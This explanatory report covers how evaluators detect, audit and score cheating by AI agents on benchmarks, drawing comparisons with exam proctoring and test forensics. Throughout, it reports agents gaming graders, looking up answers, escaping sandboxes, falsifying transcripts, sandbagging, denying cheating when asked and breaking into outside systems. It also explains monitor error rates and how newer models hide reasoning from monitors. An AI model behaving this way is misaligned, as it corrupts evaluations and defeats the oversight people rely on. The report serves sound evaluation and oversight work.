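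3. Keep the rule and the monitoring the same, but say that a violation will go into a report and will not affect the score. If cheating returns, the threatened failure was what had held it down.
4. Ask separate copies of the model whether the act is allowed under each prompt. If most say no even when no rule forbids it, then confusion was not the main cause of the cheating.

The second and third comparisons require the evaluator to tell agents things about the marking that may not be true. If false statements of this kind become common in the text models train on, models may learn to disbelieve what evaluators say about marking. Evaluators can avoid this problem by auditing the share of transcripts they say they will audit.

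### Training as integrity education

A prompt affects only the run it is used in, while training changes how a model behaves in every run. Training is the counterpart of teaching students integrity, but NIST points out that it can also teach a model to cheat if it rewards the model for exploiting loopholes in practice tasks.

Differences between models suggest that training matters a great deal and that greater skill does not make cheating inevitable. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, but among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Kouremetis and colleagues tested 22 newer models and found no systematic relationship between skill and cheating.

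Anthropic has measured the effect over several generations of its models with a test called Siren, described in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something that would help with the task outside the sandbox. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did.

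*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a weakened sandbox, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The 3.1% figure probably includes only models that used what they found, while the higher range of a fifth to a third includes all those that crossed the boundary. The higher range is the safer guide for exam security, because an agent that has only looked at an answer file may already have had the help it needed.

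The drop from 39% to 3.1% is still very large, but some of it may reflect a better ability to recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema cites the Mythos 5.2 system card. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its behavioural audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Good behaviour that depends on recognising a test is enough for a sound benchmark score, but not for predicting how the model will behave at work.

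Training is also limited as a security measure because the examiner doesn't control it. A university can teach its own students about integrity, but an evaluator has to test each model as its developer made it. If the evaluator relies on training to keep a comparison fair, the models least trained not to cheat will gain the most from cheating.

### Changing the rules or changing the test

Corbin, Dawson and Liu, in *Talk Is Cheap* (2025), describe a similar choice in universities' response to generative AI. They distinguish discursive changes, which tell students what they may do (for example, use AI for brainstorming but not for drafting), from structural changes, which alter the assessment itself (for example, by replacing part of an essay with a supervised discussion). They prefer structural changes because a rule that depends on voluntary compliance can make an assessment look secure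 when it isn't.

An anti-cheating prompt is a discursive change, while sealing the sandbox is a structural one. Eight of the 22 models still had at least one cheated pass under the severe prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend anti-cheating prompts as a first layer of protection, because they cost nothing, but not as a substitute for controls on the environment. Corbin and colleagues reach much the same conclusion about students.

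Rules and warnings seem to work better on agents than on students, however. The severe prompt cut attempted cheating by about three quarters, while the warning in the Indian exam roughly halved cheating. Combining rules with other measures can reduce it further. O’Rahilly and Kaviani tested a description of the sandbox and its rules, a tool for reporting weaknesses, and an automatic check on each action before it runs. With these measures, models reached outside the sandbox up to 96% less often. The automatic check is a structural measure, and the reporting tool is another form of the permission to stop that worked on impossible tasks.

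A rule for an agent is also easier to enforce. An evaluator who forbids web searches for the answer can find them in the transcript, whereas a university that forbids AI drafting usually can't tell who obeyed. This only helps if somebody reads the transcripts. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the published reports of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of the companies assess their models' hacking skills, but none of those four says it checked the results for cheating.

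## Proctoring and the audit of logs

A rule against cheating protects a score only if someone catches those who break it. In an exam hall, that is the proctor's job. When exams moved online, many universities gave part of that job to software that records candidates through their webcams and flags suspicious behaviour for a person to check.

### How well proctoring works on people

In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio*, Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues (2021) tested one of these programs, Proctorio, on thirty computer science students taking a test at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. They asked six of the students to cheat and another five to act nervously but answer honestly. Proctorio flagged none of the six cheaters, and a person who checked independently caught only one.

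Six cheaters is a very small sample. A program that catches 39% of cheaters would still miss all six about one time in 20, so Proctorio's true detection rate may be well above zero. These students also knew more about computers than most. Still, a university that relied on Proctorio's flags would have cleared all six. Most of the students believed online proctoring would deter cheating, and Bergmans and colleagues compare it to a placebo, which helps because people believe in it.

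Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments*, combined 49 studies with about 100,000 participants. On average, people scored 0.20 standard deviations higher without a proctor (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.31), enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The gap was smaller on tests whose answers are hard to find on the internet, which suggests that people were looking up answers.

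An average gain of 0.20 standard deviations could mean that many people cheated a little or that a few cheated a lot. If 10% of candidates gained two standard deviations each and the rest gained nothing, the average would be the same, but the ranking at the top would be badly wrong.

Evaluators of AI agents can see much more than exam proctors can. A webcam shows a face and part of a room, while a transcript records every command and its result. But evaluators struggle to recognise cheating in such a long record, and to know how often they misjudge it.

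### Signs of cheating in the results

Some kinds of cheating leave traces in the answers themselves. Person-fit statistics, a branch of data forensics, test whether a candidate's pattern of right and wrong answers fits their ability. Unlike Wollack's omega, they don't require comparing the candidate's answers with those of a suspected source.

For each question, let p be the probability that someone of the candidate's ability answers correctly. The examiner adds up log(p) for every right answer and log(1 − p) for every wrong one. Call the total L. The best-known index is

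l_z = (L − E) / SD

where E is the total to expect from an honest candidate of that ability, and SD is its standard deviation. A strongly negative value means an improbable pattern.

Suppose a test has 10 easy questions with p = 0.9 and 10 hard ones with p = 0.1. One candidate gets nine easy questions and one hard one right, while another gets five of each. Both score 10 out of 20, but the index l_z is 0 for the first candidate and about −6 for the second. The second candidate may have had the answers to some hard questions or may have been careless with the easy ones, and l_z alone doesn't show which.

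Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tried person-fit on language models. They used the answers of up to 192 models to estimate the difficulty of the questions in eight safety benchmarks. Then they looked for sandbagging, which usually means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. In this experiment, it meant that models hid their usual willingness to help with harmful requests because a prompt told them that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible.

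The researchers set the cutoff so that the method would flag 10% of ordinary models. At that cutoff, it flagged 90% of runs in which the model was extra cautious about only one category of harm, and 97% of those in which a trigger phrase switched the caution on. It flagged only 35% of runs in which the model was extra cautious throughout, because a model that shifts all its answers in one direction looks like an ordinary model with a different level of ability. Comparing the model's result with its earlier results caught 84% of those runs, and the two methods together caught 94% to 97% of each kind of run.

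These are good results for a method that needs no transcript, but every model that sandbagged had been prompted to. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that a model that varied its answers more cleverly might be harder to catch. The 10% false alarm rate is also high, since an evaluator who tested 50 honest models would have to re-examine about five of them.

Person-fit statistics could in principle detect copying by agents too. An agent that relies on published write-ups will pass the tasks that have write-ups, whether they are easy or hard. But the evaluator has to estimate each task's difficulty from other models' results, and if those models also copied, the leaked tasks will look easy. Many agent benchmarks are also small, and an honest agent may be good at cryptography and poor at attacking websites, so an unusual pattern of passes may not indicate copying.

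The same study tests a way to detect impersonation, which means reporting one model's score under another's name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put 500 questions to each of 16 online services and matched the answers with records from known models. They correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models.

Response times can reveal candidates who knew a question in advance. Suppose people who work at a candidate's usual speed take about 90 seconds over a question, and the standard deviation of the logarithm of their times is 0.4. A correct answer after 20 seconds is then about 3.8 standard deviations faster than typical on the log scale (ln(20/90) / 0.4 ≈ −3.8). One such answer may be a lucky guess, but it is difficult to find an innocent explanation for a series of them on hard questions.

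The number of steps is a better measure of an agent's speed than seconds, which depend on how busy the developer's computers are. If one run finds the flag in four steps and other runs of the same model need forty, a reviewer should read the log of the short run. It may contain a copied answer, a memorised one or a better approach.

Examiners can also set traps, for instance by circulating a false answer key. A candidate who repeats the key's mistakes on easy questions has almost certainly seen it. An evaluator can leave a decoy flag in a place that an agent solving the task honestly would not visit. If the decoy is a long random string, no agent could guess it, so submitting it is close to proof of cheating. The dummy flags in Cybench's source code would not work as decoys, because agents are supposed to read that code. Traps produce very few false accusations, but they catch only those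 who use the planted answers.

### Reading transcripts at scale

Evaluators still have to read the transcripts to find most cheating. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* lists what a full log contains. The log begins with everything the agent received, including the task text, the tools and any standing instructions to the model. Each action, result and error follows, and then the submission, the marking criteria and the grader's decision. An auditor who has only the commands can't tell whether a web search broke the rules. The instructions can be hard to recover because the benchmark, the harness and the model's developer may each have supplied some of them.

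A careful reading of the logs can also show that a score is too low. The same paper cites a scoring bug that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16% on one set of tasks. On τ-Bench Airline, a test of customer service agents, faulty and ambiguous tasks had lowered by nearly 50% the share of tasks that leading agents passed five times out of five.

CAISI had far too many transcripts for people to read them all. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a system in which language models read them first. People then confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported. NIST notes that the system found many more attempts than successes. Some agents edited their own practice copy of a target's source code, which had no effect on the real server.

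Hamin and Edelman warn that spot checks may miss cheating when it is rare. If agents cheat in 0.3% of runs, the rate CAISI found on Cybench, a reviewer who reads 50 random transcripts has a 14% chance of seeing at least one case. A 95% chance requires reading about 1,000. At the 4.8% rate on CVE-Bench, 50 transcripts would give a 91% chance.

They also recommend that evaluators publish their review methods along with their scores. Tools for this kind of review are becoming easier to get, and AISI and Meridian Labs have built an open-source tool, Inspect Scout. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* calls for evaluators to develop shared practices.

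### AISI's cheating study

AISI published the results of its own audit in July 2026. It had given five models capture-the-flag tasks, and no prompt told them to cheat. All five tried to cheat in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
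| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The figure for GPT-5.4 represents 67 of 475 runs. With samples of that size, chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

The monitor was a language model that read each run's reasoning and actions, and labelled individual actions and the run as a whole. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many it missed. AISI calls the rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

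That test probably overstates how well the monitor works, because it uses cases that people identified by hand, and the monitor may do worse on cheating that nobody has noticed yet. For its published results on what models can do, AISI also reviews transcripts by hand, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated without being caught. This is reassuring about the kinds of cheating AISI knows to look for, but it can't rule out others, since an evaluator who had missed something would honestly say the same.

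AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

Written reasoning was not much better as evidence. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model itself determines when to reason in writing. In 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases, the reasoning gave no sign of anything improper. Some models wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. An auditor who searched only the reasoning for guilty remarks would therefore miss a large share of the cases.

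### Letting the commands decide

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) audited agents for cheating in *OWE-Bench*, a benchmark of 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. They gave 14 models eight attempts at each task, for a total of 2,912 runs. They counted a run as an attempt to cheat when the agent's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended engineering, so the audit does not depend on what a model writes about itself. Language models read every run, and people checked every case that was counted.

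They found attempts in 38 runs, or 1.3%. The highest rate was 5.3%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked eighth. Only eight of the 38 attempts earned any points, and none would have changed a model's rank. Attempts to interfere with the grader all failed because it ran separately and used its own clean copy of the checking code.

The cheating rates from CAISI, AISI and OWE-Bench measure different things. CAISI reported only cheating that succeeded, and its definition can count an agent that misread the task as cheating. AISI and OWE-Bench also count failed attempts. OWE-Bench requires evidence that the agent cheated on purpose, which should exclude honest mistakes. Its low rate may also reflect precautions that AISI's tasks lacked. Before accepting a task, OWE-Bench had agents try to get a high score without doing the work, and during the test agents could search only a saved copy of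 the web.

OWE-Bench's rule lets a second auditor check a finding against the same commands, and it works just as well on a model that writes no reasoning. But it is likely to miss cheating that looks like ordinary work, such as using a memorised solution. CAISI's broader definition is better for deciding whether a score is sound, because an accidental shortcut spoils the measurement as much as a deliberate one. OWE-Bench's standard of proof is fairer for saying that a model cheats, because most readers will take that as a comment on its conduct.

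### When most alarms are false

Any monitor makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of cheating runs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of honest runs that it leaves alone. Suppose a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity reads 1,000 transcripts. How far the evaluator can trust a flag depends on how common cheating is:

| | If 5% of runs involve cheating | If 0.3% of runs involve cheating |
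|---|---|---|
| Runs with cheating | 50 | 3 |
| Cheating runs flagged | 45 | about 3 |
| Honest runs flagged | about 29 | about 30 |
| Share of flags that are right | 61% | 8% |

In both cases, a flag multiplies the odds of cheating by 30, the ratio of the monitor's true positive rate (0.90) to its false positive rate (0.03). When 5% of runs involve cheating, the odds rise from 1:19 to about 3:2. When 0.3% do, they rise from 3:997 to only about 1:11. For half of the flags to be right at that lower rate, the monitor would need a specificity of about 99.7%.

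An evaluator who published the share of flagged runs as the cheating rate would report 3.3% when the true rate was 0.3%. A monitor's rate is therefore a lower bound only if there are fewer false alarms than misses, or if people have removed the false alarms. If the monitor behind Claude Mythos Preview's 7.8% had the error rates in this example, the true rate would be about 5.5%. AISI worked to reduce false alarms, so its monitor may well have a lower false alarm rate than that, but its post does not give the error rates needed to correct the figure.

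Real monitors have come fairly close to the one in the example. METR (2025) built MALT, a dataset of 10,919 transcripts of 21 models doing software and research tasks, to measure how well monitors work. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of bad runs while wrongly flagging 5% of good ones. A flag from such a monitor multiplies the odds that a run is bad by only 16 to 18.

MALT has few natural examples, including 103 runs in which a model tried to get around the limits of a task unprompted. METR found many of these by searching for keywords and unusual scores, so they may be easier to spot than average, like AISI's test cases. Most of the other bad runs came from models that METR had told to misbehave, often in obvious ways. METR does not think a good result on MALT is enough to show that a monitor works in practice.

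With these error rates, monitors are useful for choosing which transcripts to read, but not for deciding whether an agent cheated. In the example with 0.3% cheating, the monitor flags about 33 of 1,000 transcripts, few enough for people to read. If the reviewers judge those correctly, they remove every false alarm, and the only remaining errors are the cheats that the monitor missed.

The right balance between false alarms and missed cases depends on the purpose of the audit. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* gives the example of an auditor looking for cases where a coding agent deleted a database. Such cases are rare and easy to confirm by hand, so the auditor should accept many false alarms to miss as few as possible. Someone comparing the cheating rates of two models has to measure both kinds of error for each model, because a monitor may detect one model's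 cheating more reliably than the other's.

### Live monitoring and later review

A proctor in the room can stop an exam, but someone reviewing a recording can only cancel the result. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues distinguish between monitoring a system while it operates and investigating an incident afterwards.

Reviewing logs after a run helps protect a score because the auditor can see the whole run, including whether a suspicious search led to anything, and can reread it when better tools are available. But this kind of review can be slow. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the earliest break-in by one of its models during a test, and no later audit can undo the harm to the company that the model broke into.

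Live monitoring can detect outside help within minutes. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI report about an agent that contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. An alarm is useful only if somebody has the authority to act on it and a clear rule for doing so.

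Ordinary security alerts, as well as monitors that read transcripts, can reveal an agent's attempt to break into a system. In one of AISI's tests, a set-up mistake had made the task impossible, and the agent set off such an alert when it tried to get into the evaluation system itself through an outside service. AISI says the attempt caused no damage but could have succeeded against a less secure system. Since its more serious incident in July, AISI has also monitored its tests live.

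False alarms do more harm during a run than after it. If the monitor in the example stopped every run it flagged, it would end about 30 honest runs along with three dishonest ones. A live monitor also checks each run many times. If it wrongly flags one honest step in 1,000, it will interrupt nearly 10% of honest runs that last 100 steps. Since hard tasks usually take more steps, the interrupted runs would mostly be on hard tasks, and the pass rate for the remaining runs would be too high.

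Live monitoring and log audits are therefore best used for different problems. A live monitor should stop a run that threatens people or systems outside the test, even if that means some false alarms. If the agent has only looked up an answer, the evaluator can let the run finish and deal with it later, when auditing the logs.

### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

These checks assume that the transcript is accurate. In the Hugging Face incident, agents had partly falsified about 7% of the transcripts that METR (2026) evaluated. An auditor who trusts such a transcript is like the Georgia officials who, before the erasure analysis, marked answer sheets that other people had altered.

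Rein recommends treating everything an agent produces as untrusted input and the systems that record it as critical to security. In practice, the log should come from a system the agent can't reach. A separate machine can record each command and result as it passes, and save copies during the run instead of collecting a file from the sandbox at the end. The evaluator should also keep a second record from another source, such as network traffic or the developer's own log of the model's output, and compare the two. If the transcript doesn't match the second record, that is a reason to investigate even when nothing in the transcript looks suspicious.

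A language model that reviews transcripts needs similar protection. It should treat their text as evidence, never as instructions, and should not be able to change the log.

Evaluators can also destroy evidence by accident, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt the service that its agents had taken over. Exam boards keep answer scripts until the time for appeals has passed. Evaluators could do the same with their records, with a rule that nobody repairs a compromised system before copying its records.

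Rein notes that agents are still fairly bad at hiding misbehaviour from people, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence. This is a reason to secure the logs now, while they can still show what a failure looks like.

### Newer models are harder to monitor

Monitorability is the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, output and other evidence (AISI, *Technical primer*, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, finds that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected in May.

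One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping certain content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in normal use.

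Monitors that look only at actions are also catching less. AISI had models try to escape simulated sandboxes under such a monitor. In the most weakly protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of that model's runs, so the undetected escape rate across all runs was probably closer to 16%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

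OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) similarly concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. OpenAI studied two rough indicators: how well a model reasons without writing and how well it can control what it writes. Better basic training improves the first, and reinforcement learning can improve the second.

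Access to a model's written reasoning matters less for detecting some kinds of cheating than others. On MALT, METR found that it made little difference to detecting shortcuts, because a shortcut has to appear in the agent's code or commands. An agent that looks up an answer has to send a request and receive a reply, and a log kept outside its reach will contain both, however little the model writes. For detecting sandbagging, the reasoning was essential. A model that holds back may produce only a plausible wrong answer, and METR thinks some of this behaviour leaves no trace in the transcript.

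AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Evaluators should remeasure their monitors' error rates for each new model, since a monitor that caught 90% of cheating last year may catch much less now.

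## Scoring a run after cheating is found

Once an evaluator confirms that an agent cheated in some runs, someone still has to score the model or decide that it can't be scored. Exam boards face the same decision when they doubt a candidate's result, and they have long-standing procedures for it.

### What testing bodies do with a suspect score

The College Board's *SAT Score Validity Process* describes how questionable scores are investigated on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. An investigation may start because a university finds a score inconsistent with the rest of an application, staff or other students report a concern, or two students' answers match too closely. The College Board puts the score on hold while its security team compares the student's answers, handwriting and photograph with other records. If the team finds substantial evidence that the score is invalid,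 the student can cancel it, take a free retest or ask for a further review.

The retest confirms the old score if the new one is no more than 90 points lower in each of the exam's two sections. For example, a student whose 600 in maths was questioned needs at least 510 in that section. The margin allows for a bad day. A student who confirms the old score keeps the better result in each section, while one who doesn't loses the old score but can keep the new one.

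A review board that took no part in the investigation then examines the evidence, and the College Board releases the score if even one reviewer is unconvinced. A student who loses can go to arbitration, but the arbitrator decides only whether the College Board followed its process in good faith.

ETS, which runs the GRE, also cancels scores on "substantial evidence". ETS's *Scoring Policies* for Georgia's teacher certification exams define this as enough evidence to persuade a reasonable person, and say it requires less proof than a preponderance of the evidence, the "more likely than not" standard of most civil courts. Taken literally, this would let ETS cancel a score that is slightly more likely to be valid than not. A New York law reproduced by Counsel Stack also requires substantial evidence from an investigation, and gives the test-taker a choice of remedies.

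ETS used to give candidates more protection. An ETS booklet from 2017 describes a second stage in which a separate panel reviewed the case, and one dissenting member was enough to release the score. Under the Georgia policy, the office responsible for test security makes the final decision and ETS hears no appeal. A TOEFL Resources blog post, *More on TOEFL and GRE score cancelations*, dates the end of appeals to November 2022.

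### Doubting a score without accusing anyone

A low standard of evidence is easier to defend if cancelling a score isn't a punishment. ETS deals with misconduct under a separate procedure, in which a candidate may have to leave the test centre and forfeit the fee. Someone whose score is in doubt can respond to ETS's concerns and may get a free retest. Testing irregularities, ETS's term for problems such as wrong timing or faulty equipment, can also make a score unusable.

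ABEM's *Examination Score Invalidation Policy* (2026), which covers American emergency doctors, defines an invalid score as one that is not a reasonable assessment of a test-taker's knowledge or competence. By that definition, a score can be invalid even if nobody cheated.

An agent's score can also be worthless even when the agent exploited nothing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that had to summarise a book chapter. It read the chapter and stopped without writing anything. The harness's own check marked the submission as invalid, but the harness still awarded full marks. ETS would call this an irregularity.

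Exam boards have good reason to give candidates the benefit of the doubt, because someone whose score is wrongly cancelled can lose a university place. Withholding a model's score does the model no comparable harm, so an evaluator can reasonably do it on fairly weak evidence. Saying publicly that the developer put answers in its harness could damage the company's reputation, so the evaluator should first have much stronger evidence and give the company a chance to reply. A monitor's flag may not be enough even to withhold a score, because most flags can be false when cheating is rare.

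### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was at software tasks and got three very different results. It used the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though it may work much faster.

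METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR estimates how long each task takes a person, mostly by paying professionals to do it, and gives the agent six attempts. It then fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human completion time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. With h = 2 hours and b = 1, the agent would pass 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

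Language models, keyword searches and staff all flag runs for possible cheating, and several people then review the flagged runs and settle the scores. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
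|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It also puts Sol below Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had estimated at 16 hours or more. The highest estimate would put Sol far ahead of both models. The interval for discarded attempts extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

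METR did not consider any of these figures robust, because the result depended heavily on which attempts it detected and how it scored them. Each scoring method also has a weakness. Counting the attempts as failures, for example, assumes that the agent could not have done those tasks honestly.

Counting cheating attempts as successes pushes the estimate into a range that the tasks barely cover. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. If an agent passes more than half of the longest tasks, the fitted curve reaches 50% somewhere beyond them, and a small change in the results can move that point a long way. Discarding the attempts instead left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

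METR therefore turned to benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. This was reasonable, but the evidence was weaker than a good measurement would have been. The benchmark scores came from the developer, and cheating may have affected them too. A trend is also a poor guide to whether a particular model is an exception to it.

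OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information.

Longer tasks would make high estimates less uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used a task suite for METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). That suite includes tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But an evaluator who finds cheating on those tasks must still decide how to score the run.

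### What each treatment assumes

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, once each, with these results:

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| No cheating | 50 | 25 |
| Cheating | 20 | 5 |

In an example with 100 runs, an agent cheats in 25 and passes 20 of those, and it passes 50 of the other 75. Its score is 70% if the evaluator counts the cheated passes, 50% if the evaluator fails every cheated run, and 67% (50 out of 75) if the evaluator discards the cheated runs. Hamin and Edelman suggest either discarding such runs or failing them, so two evaluators could both follow that advice and report scores 17 points apart.

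Without cheating, the agent could have scored anywhere from 50% to 75%, depending on how many of the 25 tasks it cheated on were ones it could have solved honestly. Counting cheated passes as successes gives 70%, which is below the upper limit because the agent might have honestly solved the five tasks it failed despite cheating.

The limits also hold only if the evaluator found all the cheating. If some of the 50 clean passes involved undetected cheating, the lower limit is too high. A false alarm does less harm because it only moves an honest run into the uncertain group, which widens the range unnecessarily.

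Discarding the cheated runs may look neutral, but it assumes that the agent would have solved those tasks at the same rate as the rest. That is too generous if the agent cheats mostly on hard tasks. Suppose half of the 100 tasks are easy and half are hard:

| | Clean passes | Clean failures | Cheated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy tasks | 45 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 hard tasks | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The agent solved 5 of the 25 hard tasks it attempted honestly, or 20%. At that rate, it would have solved 5 of the 25 it cheated on, for a total of 55 out of 100. Discarding the cheated runs gives a score of 67% because it removes half of the hard tasks and none of the easy ones, which makes the exam easier.

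An evaluator can correct for this by calculating the pass rate separately for easy and hard tasks (90% and 20%) and averaging the two. The result, 55%, is only an estimate. It is too high if the agent cheated on the hardest tasks, and too low if it cheated on tasks it could have solved, as agents often did on Cybench. The method also requires some clean runs at every difficulty level.

Discarding attempts can also distort the human times that models are compared with. METR calculates these times only from successful attempts. People who fail a task would probably have needed longer than those who succeed, so leaving them out makes the task look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

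### Should every cheated run fail?

Failing every cheated run is simple, and nobody has to guess what the agent would have done without cheating. It also gives developers a reason to train models not to cheat, because cheating can only lower their scores. The penalty mainly deters developers, since the agent won't remember it.

The rule works badly when a low score benefits the developer, as in a test of dangerous capabilities, because a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved looks safer than it is. Suppose a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. In the 100-task example, counting the cheated runs as failures gives the model a score of 50%, below the threshold, although its real ability may be as high as 75%.

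The scoring rule should therefore depend on what the score is for. A leaderboard can use the lower limit, because a developer that wants a higher rank can train its model to stop cheating. For a safety decision, the upper limit is the better default until someone has stronger evidence. If both limits fall on the same side of the threshold, the cheating doesn't affect the decision. If the threshold lies between them, as it does here, the evaluator should retest the model.

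Exam boards cancel an invalid score instead of replacing it with a zero. This mostly prevents universities from reading a penalty for cheating as evidence of low ability, because a university that receives no score knows it has no information about how well the student can do.

### Skill at cheating

Some cheating takes considerable skill. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* gives an example from CoreWars, a game in which small programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The agent was asked to write one strong warrior. It noticed that each opponent would play 100 rounds in a row, so it wrote a program that tried two stock strategies in the early rounds and then kept to the more successful one. This was clever, but the task was meant to measure a different skill.

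Skill at getting around restrictions is worth reporting because a model that can evade an evaluator's restrictions may be able to evade an employer's. Transformer cites tests in which OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees. In about one task in 400, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service.

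Evaluators should report skill at cheating separately from the main score. If cheated passes count toward the main score, a reader can't distinguish an agent that solved 70 tasks from one that solved 50 and cheated on 20. The number of cheated passes is also a poor measure of the skill, because it depends on how many loopholes the benchmark has and will be zero if there are none, however skilled the agent is.

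A separate test with known weaknesses would be a better way to measure how well an agent can reason about tampering with evaluations, and the evaluator should ask the agent to look for loopholes in it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions exploratory work on measuring this skill in AI systems.

### Running the test again

Agents are in some ways easier to retest than people, because they don't remember the questions from last time. But the evaluator has to choose carefully which runs to repeat.

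*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) repeats a run only if the infrastructure failed. If it also repeated runs because the agent did poorly, the score would describe the best of several attempts. The benchmark records the reason for each repeat and reports results with and without the repeated runs.

Repeating only the cheated runs causes a similar problem. Suppose an agent honestly solves a certain task in 30% of runs. In another 50% it gets stuck and cheats, and in the remaining 20% it gets stuck and fails honestly. Its true solve rate is 30%, but the measured rate depends on what the evaluator does next:

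| What the evaluator repeats | Measured solve rate |
|---|---|
| Each cheated run until it is clean, without closing the loophole | 60% |
| Each cheated run once, after closing the loophole | 45% |
| All runs, after closing the loophole | 30% |

The first approach amounts to discarding every cheated run, which gives a score of 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60. The second gives the agent another chance on half of its runs, all of which it would otherwise have failed, which adds 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15 to its score. Only the third gives the right answer. If the evaluator is comparing models, the other models should also be rerun on the repaired task, because they may have used the loophole too or may find the new version harder.

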